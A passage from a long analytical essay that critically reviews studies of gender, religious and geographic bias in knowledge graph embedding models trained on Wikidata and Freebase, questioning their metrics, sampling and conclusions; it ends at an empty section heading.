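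Du and colleagues regard the correlations as evidence that the measures are valid. The scores are unlikely to be noise, but the correlations don't show that they measure bias in the sense of an unfair difference. Du and colleagues call the census proportions "real-world biases", but one could equally call them facts and say that the model's stereotypes about occupations are fairly accurate. Someone looking for distortions would want to know for which occupations the scores depart from the census, and a single correlation can't show that.

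A correlation also doesn't measure how large the scores are, so doubling every score would leave it unchanged. Psychologists who study the accuracy of stereotypes therefore also measure discrepancies, or how many percentage points a belief is off. Bias scores have no natural unit, so a researcher would have to convert the model's scores into probabilities for women and men before comparing them with the census in this way.

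Comparing the census with a plain count of the men and women in each Freebase occupation would also help. If the counts matched the census as well as the bias scores do, we would learn something about Freebase from the correlation but little about what the model added.

### Are people's stereotypes accurate?

The profiling work relies on a disputed claim in psychology that the stereotypes a culture shares are highly accurate, especially those about race, gender and other demographic groups. Ilievski and colleagues cite research by Lee Jussim and his co-workers for this claim, and conclude that a machine can reliably infer such profiles from facts about individuals. But even if Americans' beliefs about Americans are accurate, a model can learn the same beliefs from Wikidata only if the people in Wikidata resemble the population. Ilievski and colleagues say they assume their sample is unbiased.

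Jussim argues in *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2017), a summary of his 2012 book, that people's perceptions of groups are at least moderately accurate, and often highly so, and that psychologists have greatly overstated the power of bias. He counts a belief as accurate if it correlates with a criterion such as the census at 0.4 or more, a standard that all five correlations in the table above would meet. His evidence is strongest for beliefs averaged over many people; individuals' beliefs are less accurate. He acknowledges, however, that Americans exaggerate political differences and that beliefs about national character match the results of personality questionnaires poorly.

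The psychologists Bian and Cimpian object that this evidence concerns the wrong kind of belief. They distinguish statistical beliefs, such as "fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", from generic beliefs, such as "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus". People accept the generic statement despite the low percentage, and reject "books are paperbacks" although most books are. Similarly, more people hold the generic belief that Muslims are terrorists than that Muslims are female, though most would know, if asked for the numbers, that far more Muslims are female than are terrorists.

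Accurate estimates of percentages therefore wouldn't show that generic beliefs are accurate. Bian and Cimpian also think generic beliefs matter more in practice than beliefs about percentages. In a 2012 experiment by Khemlani and colleagues, both kinds of belief helped predict what participants expected of an unfamiliar member of a category, but the effect of generic beliefs was 53% larger. Generic statements also mislead people who don't know the facts. Participants who heard an unfamiliar generic statement mostly assumed it applied to more than 90% of the category.

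Jussim replied in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. He accuses his critics of demonstrating a mental process and then presuming, without a test, that it leads to inaccuracy. The objection has some merit, because a generic statement contains no number to compare with a census. But the experiments with unfamiliar statements did ask for numbers, and participants gave far higher percentages than people need to see before they accept such a statement.

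Much of the disagreement is about what to call a stereotype and how to describe partial accuracy. In Nautilus' *Why Did a Major Paper Ignore Evidence About Gender Stereotypes*, Jussim criticises a review by Naomi Ellemers that credits gender stereotypes with "a kernel of truth". PsyPost's *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* describes a study in which Alice Eagly and Judith Hall take up the same phrase and recommend thinking of an avocado instead of an apple, presumably because an avocado has a much larger stone. They found that people are better at judging which sex scores higher on a trait than by how much, and that they exaggerate some differences and minimise others. Bordalo and colleagues quote Schneider's older summary that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate".

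The accuracy of an expectation also doesn't show what causes a difference. The University of Bern's *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society* describes a 2026 study of many nations by Christa Nater and colleagues, which connects gender stereotypes to the roles that women and men hold in each society. If so, people's expectations, census data and a knowledge base may match on nurses because all three reflect the same division of work. Nater expects campaigns against the stereotypes to succeed only if the positions of women and men become more equal.

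A model trained on triples has only statistical expectations. But the workers in the crowd study were guessing about individual strangers, and the experiment by Khemlani and colleagues suggests that such guesses depend more on generic beliefs than on statistical ones. So people could know the percentages and still guess differently from a model that had learned them perfectly. This is the best argument that facts alone can't reproduce human expectations, though it rests on experiments about categories in general, not on the crowd data.

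### The man who speaks Inuktitut

Ilievski and colleagues presume that most people would expect their Inuktitut speaker to be Canadian, Catholic and Conservative. Based on Canadian data, "Canadian" is a safe guess, but "Catholic" is not, and "Conservative" fits only some years.

Most speakers of Inuktitut live in the Canadian Arctic, many in Nunavut. In Canada's 2001 census, 58% of Nunavut's residents were Anglican and 23% Catholic. Nunavut has one seat in the federal parliament, which a Conservative won in 2008 and 2011. A Liberal won it in 2015, when the Conservative candidate came third with about a quarter of the vote, and New Democrats won it in 2019 and 2021. "Conservative" was a sensible guess in 2011 but out of date by 2018, when the paper appeared. These figures are only a rough check because they include people in Nunavut who don't speak Inuktitut.

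"Catholic" would be a better guess for a Canadian if we knew nothing else about them, since Catholics are the country's largest denomination. The presumed answer seems to be based on the wider group alone, without the information that the language adds.

Nobody asked the crowd workers about this man, because all their descriptions were of Americans. Ilievski and colleagues do not report what the autoencoder predicts for him, but it could easily have learned to predict "Conservative". Wikidata probably lists a party for few Inuktitut speakers, and the best known of them may well be Leona Aglukkaq, the Conservative who held the Nunavut seat from 2008 to 2015 and served in the federal cabinet.

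## How far do the stereotypes come from the records, and how far from the model?

A stereotype in a model's predictions can come from unequal history, from the choice of people to include, from the choice of facts to record, or from the model itself. Suppose a model predicts "Conservative" as the political party of a speaker of Inuktitut. Voters in Nunavut did elect a Conservative for some years. The few speakers with an entry in Wikidata may mostly be politicians, and editors seldom record a party for anyone else. With so few examples, the model may also rely on what it has learned about other Canadians.

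### History and the choice of people

Kronk's figure of 28.7% women among people with a stated gender dates from August 2026. *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (2015) found 15.6% when Wikidata was a little over two years old. The share has probably risen, but the two counts are not strictly comparable. Kronk's figures cover 6.5 million people, fewer than the 9 million that *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased* (Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer, 2021) found in a full copy of Wikidata five years earlier.

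Much of the remaining gap exists because few women in the past could hold the positions that make people famous. Women are 23% of biography subjects born in 1963 but 29% of those born in 1983, according to TexLibris, a blog of the University of Texas Libraries. *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia* (Koren, 2025) examines five lists of essential topics that Wikipedia editors maintain. Women are 5% to 10% of the people on the four shorter lists and 16.8% of the 14,645 people on the longest. A list of everyone who ever lived would be about half women, so their share should keep rising as the standard for inclusion falls.

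Koren extrapolates that women should make up roughly 25% of the two million most notable people in history. The figure for English Wikipedia was 20.3% in March 2026, according to WikiProject Women in Red, a group of editors who write about women. By this estimate, history accounts for most of the gap between 20.3% and 50%, and editors' choices account for about five points. Koren calls the exercise "rather pseudo-scientific", and the underlying lists depend on editors' judgement. For a collection of 6.5 million people, the same extrapolation gives about 29%, almost exactly what Kronk found in Wikidata. The match may be a coincidence, but Ripoll and colleagues also cite a finding that Wikidata reflects the real balance of the sexes while Wikipedia exaggerates the imbalance.

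Professional editors do no better at including women. In *Cartographier le fossé des genres dans les ressources biographiques*, Martel and Villeneuve (2026) put the share of women at about 11% across 101 biographical dictionaries, encyclopedias and similar works. Who gets included also varies by field and changes over time. According to ThePrint's *Wikipedia's gender gap is reversing* (2026), the physicist Donna Strickland had no Wikipedia page until she won a Nobel Prize. The article also describes a study of biology professors at 146 American universities, which found that women are now more likely than men to have a page. Bayer and Czarking0 (2026) write in *Women in blue?* that the trend reversed in 2022.

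The geographical imbalance is larger. Western Europe and North America have 14% of the world's population but about 53% of the citizenship statements in Kronk's data. Only 2.5% of the birthplaces that Kronk could classify are rural, compared with a global baseline of 27.4%.

An overall shortage of women links women to particular occupations only if the standard for inclusion favors men more in some occupations than in others. If female actors get an entry as easily as male actors, but female physicists get one less easily than male physicists, the share of women who are actors will be higher in Wikidata than in the world, and the share who are physicists will be lower.

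### Which facts editors enter

Radstok and colleagues found that 78% of the 9 million people in Wikidata in 2021 had a recorded gender and 70% had a recorded occupation. But over 97% had no recorded religion, and over 83% had no recorded language. Kronk found a recorded sexual orientation for only 0.23% of people in 2026.

Some of these blanks are deliberate. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators*, a 2023 study of how to remove personal details from text, reproduces Wikidata's instructions to editors. Editors must meet a "VERY high standard of proof" to enter an ethnicity. They may enter a sexual orientation only if the person has stated it unambiguously or historians widely agree on it after the person's death.

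Radstok and colleagues suggest two other reasons why the records are uneven. The first is availability, because bots copy in whatever they can easily import. "Researcher" is the most common occupation, at 20%, because of imports from academic papers. An import may also explain why over 7% of the people with a recorded language in Kronk's data speak or write Czech, the language of about 0.15% of the world's population. The second reason is what editors care about, which is how Radstok and colleagues explain why a concentration camp is the second most common place of death in Wikidata.

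Editors also record more about some groups than others. *SQuIREL* (2026), which measures how detailed Wikidata's records are, found that British writers have richer records than Nigerian writers on all six of its measures. The differences between women and men were smaller. *Quantifying the Gap* (Zhang and Terveen, 2021) likewise found that records of men and women are similar in quality. A model therefore has much less evidence about a Nigerian writer than about a British one, whatever the writer's gender.

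### When editors record mainly the unusual cases

People tend to mention what is unusual, which Kraft and Usbeck discuss as reporting bias. For example, people rarely write that a banana is yellow. This tendency can make the base rates in a knowledge base badly wrong.

Sexual orientation is the clearest case. Of the 15,240 people whose orientation Wikidata states, only 24.5% are heterosexual. Kronk estimates from two international surveys that the figure for the general population is about 88%. The discrepancy follows from a simple relation:

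odds in the records = odds in the population × (recording rate for one value / recording rate for the other)

Among people whose sexual orientation is recorded in Wikidata, 75.5% are not heterosexual, compared with 12% in the surveys. These shares correspond to odds of 3.1 and 0.136. If the surveys also hold for the people in Wikidata, the ratio of the two odds implies that editors are about 23 times as likely to record an orientation when it is not heterosexual.

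A model that ignores blanks, as the autoencoder does, would learn that 24.5% of people are heterosexual. Always guessing the most common entry would do even worse, because it would label everyone gay (41.2% of entries). The usual test would not reveal the mistake, as the facts held out for testing come from the same records. Treating every blank as "heterosexual" doesn't solve the problem either, since it raises the heterosexual share to over 99.8%.

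A false base rate is not yet a false stereotype, which requires a difference between groups. Take an invented example in which 10% of politicians and 10% of footballers belong to a minority religion, M. Editors record the religion of 5% of the people outside M in both occupations. They record it for half of the politicians in M, whose faith attracts comment, but for only a tenth of the footballers in M:

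| | In M | Not in M | Recorded as M | Recorded as other | Share of M in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 politicians | 100 | 900 | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| 1,000 footballers | 100 | 900 | 10 | 45 | 18% |

A model trained on these records would predict that M is about three times as common among politicians as among footballers, although it is equally common in both groups. If editors had recorded M for half of the footballers in M, as they did for the politicians, both shares would be 53%. The base rate would still be wrong, but nothing in the records would lead the model to associate M with politics.

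Selective recording may affect the data on ethnicity. African Americans make up 22.4% of the people with a stated ethnicity in Kronk's data and "Euro-Americans" 12.8%, although white Americans greatly outnumber Black Americans. Editors apparently treat being white as the default and leave it out. Selective recording might also contribute to the link between "terrorist" and Islam that Fisher and colleagues found, if editors are more likely to record a terrorist's religion when it is Islam. We can't tell from the counts alone whether they are.

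Statisticians call a value "missing not at random" when the chance that it is missing depends on the value itself. Kronk's tests suggest that this is true of sexual orientation and ethnicity, and that blanks for gender, citizenship, birthplace and occupation depend mostly on other recorded facts. The tests can't prove this without the missing values.

### Is the model biased, or the data?

Radstok and colleagues attributed the stereotypes to the data. They trained TransE and DistMult on a small part of Wikidata, with 4,905 men and 717 women. They used each model to find the 100 people most likely to have a given occupation, and compared the share of women among them with the share in the data. After adding about 2,900 women from the full Wikidata, they repeated the experiment. They reasoned that a model was reflecting the data if its predictions differed from the data only before the women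 were added. If the difference remained, either the model was biased or it had learned something that their counts missed.

The table gives the percentage of women in the data and in each model's predictions:

| Occupation | Original data | TransE | DistMult | Enlarged data | TransE | DistMult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | 13.4 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 33.9 | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| Writer | 24.8 | 25.3 | 28.0 | 34.7 | 74.7 | 61.0 |
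| Actor | 57.1 | 61.6 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| Footballer | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 49.5 | 91.9 | 50.0 |
| Physicist | 1.8 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 26.5 | 44.0 | 58.0 |

The data clearly matter a great deal. With almost no women footballers in the records, both models predicted almost none, and the new records changed that completely. But the predictions matched the data much less closely after those records were added, when TransE missed the share of women footballers by 42 points. Radstok and colleagues think the larger number of people made the predictions more variable. Chance in picking 100 names can't explain the result, however, because if half of the candidates are women, a random 100 will nearly always include between 40 and 60 women rather than 92.

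The way Radstok and colleagues chose the extra women is a better explanation. They preferred women whose records used many of the relations already in the data and pointed to things already in the graph, so the added footballers may fit the pattern of a footballer better than the average man does. Looking only at the top of the ranking magnifies such a difference. If the scores of both sexes follow bell curves of equal width, women would fill 92 of the top 100 places even if the average woman scored only about one standard deviation above the average man.

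Since DistMult got 50% from the same records, the model must matter too. Radstok and colleagues suggest that DistMult is more accurate because it can represent more complicated patterns. But in their second experiment, on DBpedia, women were 57% of the athletes in the enlarged data and only 22% of those DistMult predicted. Radstok and colleagues also point out that the models mostly predicted more women than the data contained, and conclude that the models are less biased than the data. But a model that predicts 75% women among writers when the data has 35% has not learned the records well, so the result is reassuring only if the aim is simply to list more women.

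### Tests that reward a skew

Developers choose between models by their test scores, and Rossi, Firmani and Merialdo (2021), in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings or Bias Graph Embeddings?*, argue that models score higher on the usual tests if they learn the skew in the data. In one standard subset of Freebase, 1,164 of the 1,210 training facts about the currency of a film's budget give the US dollar, as do 146 of the 151 test facts. The models they examined were right whenever the answer was the dollar and wrong otherwise, so they scored 97%, the same as a program that always answers "dollar".

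They looked for three patterns that make a test question easy:

- A relation nearly always has the same answer, as gender does in a data set of men. They set the threshold at 75% of the training facts.
- A relation has a default answer alongside others, as when most people's lists of languages include English.
- One relation almost implies another. In one data set, for instance, the creator of a television programme is nearly always its producer.

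They then removed the questions that fitted any of these patterns and rescored nine models without retraining them. On the part of Freebase with the dollar example, the share of questions TransE answered correctly at the first attempt fell from 21.7% to 15.3%. On a test set from YAGO, another knowledge base, it fell from 40.6% to 8.3%. Much of the YAGO drop is unrelated to social groups, because two of its relations, "affiliated to" and "plays for", are almost interchangeable.

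The score of a program that uses explicit rules instead of embeddings fell about as much, so Rossi and colleagues conclude that the cause is the data rather than the technique. The lower scores alone are weak evidence of bias, because removing easy questions from a test lowers even a good model's score. The currency example is more informative, but it may result from keeping only the top guess. A model could correctly give the dollar a probability of 96% and never name another currency. The study does establish that a high test score is no evidence against a skew, and that choosing models by such scores may favor those that rely on the skew most.

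### Tracing a bias to single triples

Du and colleagues tried to find the particular facts behind a bias. The direct way would be to delete one triple, train the model again and see how the group bias of an occupation changes. Training is too slow to do this for millions of triples, so they again used influence functions, as they did to estimate the effect of changing a person's gender. For a single triple, the estimate is

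change in bias ≈ (1/|G|) · (slope of the bias) · H⁻¹ · (pull of the triple)

|G| is again the number of triples. The pull is the direction and strength with which the triple moves the vectors in training, and the slope is how the group bias responds when the vectors move. H, the Hessian matrix, represents how firmly all the other triples hold the vectors in place. It is normally enormous and hard to invert. With squared distances, its entries depend only on how often people, occupations and relations occur in the data. Du and colleagues simplify it further until inverting it amounts to dividing by k, which again depends on how many links the person has.

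A positive result means that the occupation would lean further towards men without the triple, so the triple pushes it towards women. As expected, most such triples are about women.

To check the estimates, they removed the 500 triples with the highest estimated influence on an occupation's bias, retrained the model, and measured the new bias. They repeated this with larger removals, in steps of 500 up to 5,000 triples. The correlation between the estimated and actual change in bias was above 0.95 for every occupation. Removing the same number of random triples hardly changed the bias, so the method does find triples that affect it.

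The correlation is weaker evidence for the estimates than it seems. Each set of removed triples contains the previous one, so the estimated and actual changes both grow with the size of the set, and they would correlate strongly even if many single estimates were poor. Correlation also ignores scale. In the plot for mathematicians, the estimated change reaches about 0.17, while the actual change reaches only about 0.05. The estimates are therefore better for ranking triples than for calculating how much each contributes.

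Among the most influential 1% of triples for singers, 74% of those pushing towards women and 78% of those pushing towards men state somebody's occupation. The bias therefore comes mainly from the record of which men and women hold which jobs, rather than from indirect evidence such as schools or prizes. The method favors this result to some extent, because the simplified H gives no influence to triples more than two links away from the occupation.

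Triples about people with many links had almost no influence. Du and colleagues suspect that a vector that has to fit hundreds of facts fits each one less closely, and so has less effect on any one of them. Dividing by k also builds this result into the estimate. If the estimate is right, a famous woman engineer with a long record changes what the model associates with engineers less than a woman engineer with a short record does.

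Influence functions can't measure how much of a bias the model adds, because they hold the model and its training method fixed and attribute the outcome to individual triples. They would trace TransE's prediction that 92% of footballers are women to individual triples too, though DistMult predicted 50% from the same data.

### Publishers, restaurateurs and animators

When a score disagrees with the records, the model seems the obvious source of the disagreement. Base rates can explain the score for "publisher", which Fisher and colleagues thought was such a case, because publishers were nine times as common among the Jewish people in Wikidata as among the African Americans.

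"Publisher" is typical of the 20 occupations most associated with Jewish people. Wikidata had more African Americans than Jewish people in 14 of them, but as a share of each group, all except "restaurateur" were more common among the Jewish people.

If publishers and restaurateurs were as common among the Jewish people in the records as among the African Americans, we would expect about two Jewish people in each occupation. Sixteen Jewish publishers is far too many to be chance, but having one Jewish restaurateur instead of two could easily be chance. The records therefore don't clearly link "restaurateur" to either group, and the model's score for it probably comes from other facts about these few people, or from noise.

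The base rates may come from selective recording. Editors had entered "Jewish" for only 1,588 people. If they did so more readily for publishers and economists than for footballers, the ninefold difference would partly reflect the editors' expectations, and the model would have learned that difference accurately from the records.

Base rates cannot explain the results for both "animator" and "singer". The group bias for "animator" leaned slightly towards women, although the data had 5.7 male animators for every female one. The group bias for "singer" leaned slightly towards men, although the ratio was only 1.3. Du and colleagues do not give the ratio of men to women in their data as a whole, but base rates would make animators lean female only if it were above 5.7, and singers lean male only if it were below 1.3.

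Something other than the number of men and women must be involved, but it isn't necessarily a fault in the model, because group bias also reflects other differences between the sexes. For example, male animators may more often have other careers that make their records less typical of the occupation. Comparing the records of male and female animators with similar careers could test this.

### The same score on different samples

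Das and colleagues studied how much measured bias depends on whose records are used. They trained TransE and ComplEx on one graph of 22 million triples about people from 13 countries and regions. They then calculated Fisher and colleagues' bias score separately for each place and compared the 20 occupations most associated with men or women.

The overlap of two lists is the number of occupations on both, divided by the number on at least one. For occupations associated with men, the American list had an average overlap of 0.32 with the other 12 lists under TransE, or about 10 of the 20 occupations in common. Under ComplEx, the average was 0.15, or about five in common. The Kenyan list shared only about two occupations with the others under either model.

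Das and colleagues trained each model only once and used the same vectors for every country, so differences between the countries' lists don't show that a model contains different stereotypes about each one. With ComplEx, the choice of people can't affect the score. The lists can differ only because the researchers left out any occupation not held by at least one man and one woman from the country, which left 100 occupations for Kenya and 1,886 for the United States. With their version of TransE, the choice of people can also make the lists differ.

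Das and colleagues also compared each of the model's lists with a ranking based on the counts alone. For the top 20 occupations in the count-based ranking, they averaged 1/r₁ − 1/r₂, where r₁ is the rank by counts and r₂ the rank by the model's score. The averages ranged from 0.07 to 0.18, which is the highest possible value and would mean that all 20 had dropped far down the model's list. The average was about that high for American and German men under TransE, so the two rankings had almost nothing in common at the top. Das and colleagues attribute this to the embedding method, but some of it comes from ranking the counts by the difference between shares. Ranking them by the ratio of the shares would be a fairer comparison.

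The results can depend on the rule for including occupations, even within a single data set. Fisher and colleagues required 20 people per occupation, while Du and colleagues required 400 and at least one person of each sex. Fisher and colleagues' two gender lists for Wikidata contain 40 occupations. Eight of these, including military commander and abbess, had people of only one sex, so requiring both sexes would have removed them.

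## Does the bias differ between kinds of model and between countries?

Two models trained on the same records can tie almost entirely different occupations most strongly to men. Das and colleagues listed the 80 occupations that TransE and ComplEx each tied most strongly to men in each country. The two lists shared only about two occupations for the United States and about 66 for Kenya. But there were 1,886 usable occupations for the United States and only 100 for Kenya, so lists drawn at random would share about three and 64. The overlap was therefore close to chance in both countries.

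These lists came from Fisher and colleagues' nudge, whose results do not compare well across kinds of model. Comparing the models' predictions is fairer, because all models produce them in the same form.

### Two kinds of parity

Suppose a knowledge base contains 100 men and 100 women, and 40 of the men and 10 of the women are bankers. Two models guess who is a banker:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
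| Actual bankers | 40 | 10 |
| Model A guesses "banker" for | 40 | 10 |
| and is right about | 32 | 8 |
| Model B guesses "banker" for | 25 | 25 |
| and is right about | 25 | 10 |

Demographic parity requires a model to guess an occupation equally often for both groups:

P(guess = banker | man) = P(guess = banker | woman)

Model B satisfies it, at 25% for each sex. Model A does not, at 40% and 10%.

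Predictive parity requires the guesses to be equally reliable, so that the same share of the people called bankers really are bankers:

P(banker | guess = banker, man) = P(banker | guess = banker, woman)

Model A satisfies this one, since 80% of its guesses are right for each sex. Model B fails, because it is right about all 25 men but only 10 of the 25 women.

The conflict arises because the true rates differ. In each group,

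share guessed × precision = true share × recall

Precision is the share of the model's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of the actual bankers that it finds. A model can meet both parities and still have unequal recall. If there are 10 women bankers and 40 men bankers, and the model names 10 women and 10 men and is right about 8 of each, it finds 80% of the women bankers but only 20% of the men.

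Equal recall is a separate standard called equality of opportunity. Model A meets it, with a recall of 80% for each sex, and also meets predictive parity. Schwertmann and colleagues write that a known theorem rules out this combination, but the theorem applies only if the model must also make false guesses equally often for both sexes. Model A does not, since it wrongly identifies 13% of male non-bankers as bankers, compared with 2% of female non-bankers.

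### Scanning every relation for bias

Most researchers decide in advance to look at gender or religion. Keidar, Zhong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs* that this choice reflects the researcher's preconceptions and can miss less obvious attributes, such as a postcode or a first name. Their software trains a classifier to predict people's professions from pre-trained embeddings, and scores every common relation for bias. They tried it on TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and RotatE, a newer relative of TransE.

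Keidar and colleagues measure demographic parity by adding up the differences in how often a model guesses each profession for two groups. Half of this total is the share of one group's guesses that would have to change to match the other's. On part of Freebase, gender scored between 0.13 and 0.19, depending on the model, and nationality between 0.28 and 0.36. Nationality also scored highest on predictive parity, so they suggest it as the relation to correct.

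Group size may explain some of this result. Gender has two large groups, while nationality has many small ones. The score for a relation is an unweighted average over its values, and chance differences between groups always raise it because the score ignores their direction. If six professions were equally common, a group of ten people would score nearly 0.6 by chance. Keidar and colleagues removed only values that appeared fewer than ten times in the test data.

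On Wikidata5M, a large extract from Wikidata, the position someone plays on a team had the highest demographic parity score, at 1.11 to 1.26, followed by sport. Keidar and colleagues would not correct for either, since being a goalkeeper more or less implies the profession. They single out given name, which scored 0.51 to 0.63, because a name should not normally affect a person's job.

Gender is missing from that table because, as Schwertmann and colleagues later found, Wikidata5M includes a gender for only 384 of its 1.5 million people, apparently due to a fault in how its makers matched Wikidata to Wikipedia. Given names may therefore have scored high partly because they reveal gender. This kind of scan can rank only relations that are in the data, and a person still has to judge which high scores are a problem.

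The four models ranked the relations in a similar order on demographic parity, which Keidar and colleagues take as a sign that the bias comes from the data or the classifier. On the nudge measure, the order depended on the model. Gender scored highest with TransE and DistMult, while language scored highest with ComplEx and RotatE. ComplEx ranked "Prime Minister of Canada" third among the most female professions, although only one woman, Kim Campbell, had held the office.

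The predictive parity scores are harder to use. Keidar and colleagues describe the measure as precision but print the formula for recall. The classifier was also right only about half the time on the Freebase data, where it chose among six classes.

### Models that can also read

Schwertmann and colleagues asked whether link prediction models that include a language model are more biased than those that use the knowledge graph alone. Their data set has 3.1 million facts about 1.27 million people. They took most of the facts from Wikidata5M and added the missing genders from a newer copy of Wikidata.

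The graph-only models were TransE, DistMult and RotatE. The other kind was SimKGC, which builds on BERT, a small language model from 2018. SimKGC reads a description of each person from the opening section of their English Wikipedia article and learns to match it to the right answer. Schwertmann and colleagues trained two versions, each with a different way of choosing false examples.

They took each model's top guess for a person's occupation and compared the sexes on eight common occupations and a ninth class for all others. The figures are in per cent, apart from the gap in the first column:

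| Model | Gap between men's and women's share of the guesses | Precision, men / women | Recall, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.51 | 4.3 / 4.2 | 9 / 5 |
| DistMult | 0.47 | 4.3 / 4.7 | 10.9 / 10.8 |
| RotatE | 0.32 | 4.1 / 4.4 | 8 / 5 |
| SimKGC, basic | 0.57 | 49 / 45 | 32 / 41 |
| SimKGC, extended | 0.54 | 51 / 49 | 31 / 43 |

The gaps are generally larger for SimKGC, and Schwertmann and colleagues conclude that it is more biased. They attribute this to the text it uses.

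The first column only weakly supports that conclusion. Schwertmann and colleagues call it demographic parity, but it compares the number of men and women among the people labeled as lawyers. Since 85% of the people in the test were men, a perfect model would have a gap of about 0.67, larger than any in the table. Bourli's equal number approach has the same drawback. It counts novelist as a male occupation because 19 of the novelists were men and 14 were women, although the occupation was about four times as common among the women in the test as among the men.

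Accuracy is a better explanation for the gaps in precision. The graph-only models were right in about one guess in 25, which leaves little room for their precision to differ between the sexes. Schwertmann and colleagues acknowledge this. The scoring may also have made those models look worse than they are, because only the occupation in the test set counts as correct. If the test set listed someone as a lawyer and the training data also listed them as a politician, "politician" may have counted as a mistake.

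Schwertmann and colleagues define harmful bias as doing worse for women, but SimKGC found women's occupations more often than men's. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the test included only 149 women and the averages give all nine classes equal weight. Only one of the women was a footballer, so getting her occupation right or wrong changed women's average recall by 11 points, about as much as the difference between the sexes.

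They also checked whether SimKGC exaggerated the gender imbalance in the data, and the results suggest that it reduced it. Averaged across the occupations it guessed, women made up 23% of the people, compared with about 15% in the data. Women were 40% of the people it guessed were poets, but 25% of the actual poets. They were also 20% of the people it guessed were screenwriters, although the test had no women screenwriters.

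None of these checks isolates the effect of the text. The opening of a Wikipedia article usually states the person's occupation and often uses "he" or "she", so the text gives SimKGC much of the information that the other models have to infer. Retraining SimKGC on descriptions without pronouns would show how much the gender cues in the text matter.

### AuditLP and its 21 countries

In the 2025 study discussed earlier, Das and Soni applied their method, AuditLP, to Wikidata's records for 20 countries and the Arabian Peninsula, with a separate set of embeddings for each place. They compared men with women, and people aged 19 to 45 with people aged 60 to 90. The four models were TransE, DistMult, a graph neural network called CompGCN, and GeKC, which turns score functions like those of the older models into probabilities.

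For each occupation with at least two men and two women, they hid the occupation of half the people who had it and trained the embeddings on the rest. They then added an equal number of people without the occupation. A separate classifier used the vectors for the person, the relation and the occupation to predict whether the person had that occupation. They trained it on 80% of these cases and tested it on the other 20%.

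Averaged over occupations and places, the results in per cent were:

| | TransE | DistMult | CompGCN | GeKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, gender experiment | 86.5 | 82.7 | 81.6 | 93.0 |
| Recall, men / women | 90 / 86 | 84 / 83 | 85 / 85 | 90 / 81 |
| False positives, men / women | 15 / 16 | 17 / 20 | 13 / 13 | 7 / 7 |
| Recall, young / old | 87 / 85 | 85 / 83 | 82 / 83 | 92 / 88 |
| False positives, young / old | 15 / 19 | 18 / 22 | 16 / 14 | 6 / 4 |

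Most of the gaps are small. The largest is nine points, between recall for men and for women with GeKC, which is also the most accurate model. A model can therefore be accurate overall without doing equally well for both sexes.

Das and Soni then label each occupation in each place. They call an occupation male-biased if recall is higher for men by more than a threshold, or if recall is equal and false positives are more common for men. They call it neutral if both differences are under one percentage point. In the United States, real estate broker was male-biased and pornographic actor was female-biased. Engineer, economist and professor were male-biased in France, Germany and Spain. Boxer and police officer were biased towards the young almost everywhere, and computer scientist towards the old.

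"Male-biased" means that the classifier recognises the men in an occupation more reliably than the women, not that the occupation has more men or that the model would guess it more often for a man. The labels are also based on very few people. If ten women in a country have an occupation, about one of them ends up in the test set, so women's recall is either 0% or 100%.

### North and South, or long and short records?

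Das and Soni compared places by counting how many occupations in each place met each of the five conditions: two for male bias, two for female bias and one for neutrality. They then used an algorithm to cluster the places by these counts, which produced three groups each for TransE and DistMult and two each for the other two models. They say the groups match the division between the Global North and the Global South for all four models.

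The match is only approximate. With CompGCN, Brazil falls in the northern group, and Israel, New Zealand and South Korea fall in the southern one. With GeKC, Spain and Russia are in the southern group and Argentina is in the northern one. For DistMult, Das and Soni merge the middle group with the northern one because they consider the two similar on measures such as income. But the middle group's average income per head is $28,276, which is nearer to the southern group's $12,298 than to the northern group's $47,125.

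The counts are also totals rather than shares, so a place with more occupations on record will have higher counts on most of the five conditions even if the model treats it exactly like the others. Wikidata covers rich countries much more fully, so a split between places with more and fewer recorded occupations would look a lot like one between North and South.

The 2023 study by Das and colleagues provides a rough check, because it lists the number of usable occupations for 12 of the same places. Here they are with the group each model put them in, where 1 is the northern group and the highest number is the southern one:

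| Place | Occupations in 2023 | TransE | DistMult | CompGCN | GeKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,886 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1,272 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Germany | 1,183 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 1,153 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 746 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 683 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Russia | 676 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Brazil | 527 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| India | 430 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
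| Argentina | 420 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| South Africa | 290 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Arabia | 200 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

With CompGCN, the number of occupations separates the two groups perfectly, and it explains why Brazil is grouped with the North. With DistMult, the first group is exactly the seven places with the most occupations. Argentina is the main exception, since TransE and GeKC group it with countries that have far longer records. The two studies used slightly different rules for including occupations, but differences in coverage explain the groupings at least as well as differences in culture.

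Using shares instead of totals would remove part of the problem. A better test would be to cut the number of American records to match South Africa's and repeat the analysis. If the United States then moved to the other group, the divide would come from coverage.

Das and Soni also looked for occupations with opposite biases in the North and the South. They report that intellectual work tends to be male-biased in the North and female-biased in the South, while physical work shows the reverse, and they connect this to women's place in the labour market. But with TransE, "businessperson", "physician" and "photographer" are listed under both patterns, presumably because an occupation was listed if it showed the bias in just one country in a group. Swimmers are female-biased in the North with TransE but male-biased there with CompGCN. Even a consistent pattern would reflect whose occupations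 the classifier identifies correctly rather than how many men and women do each job.

### Do language models exaggerate group differences?

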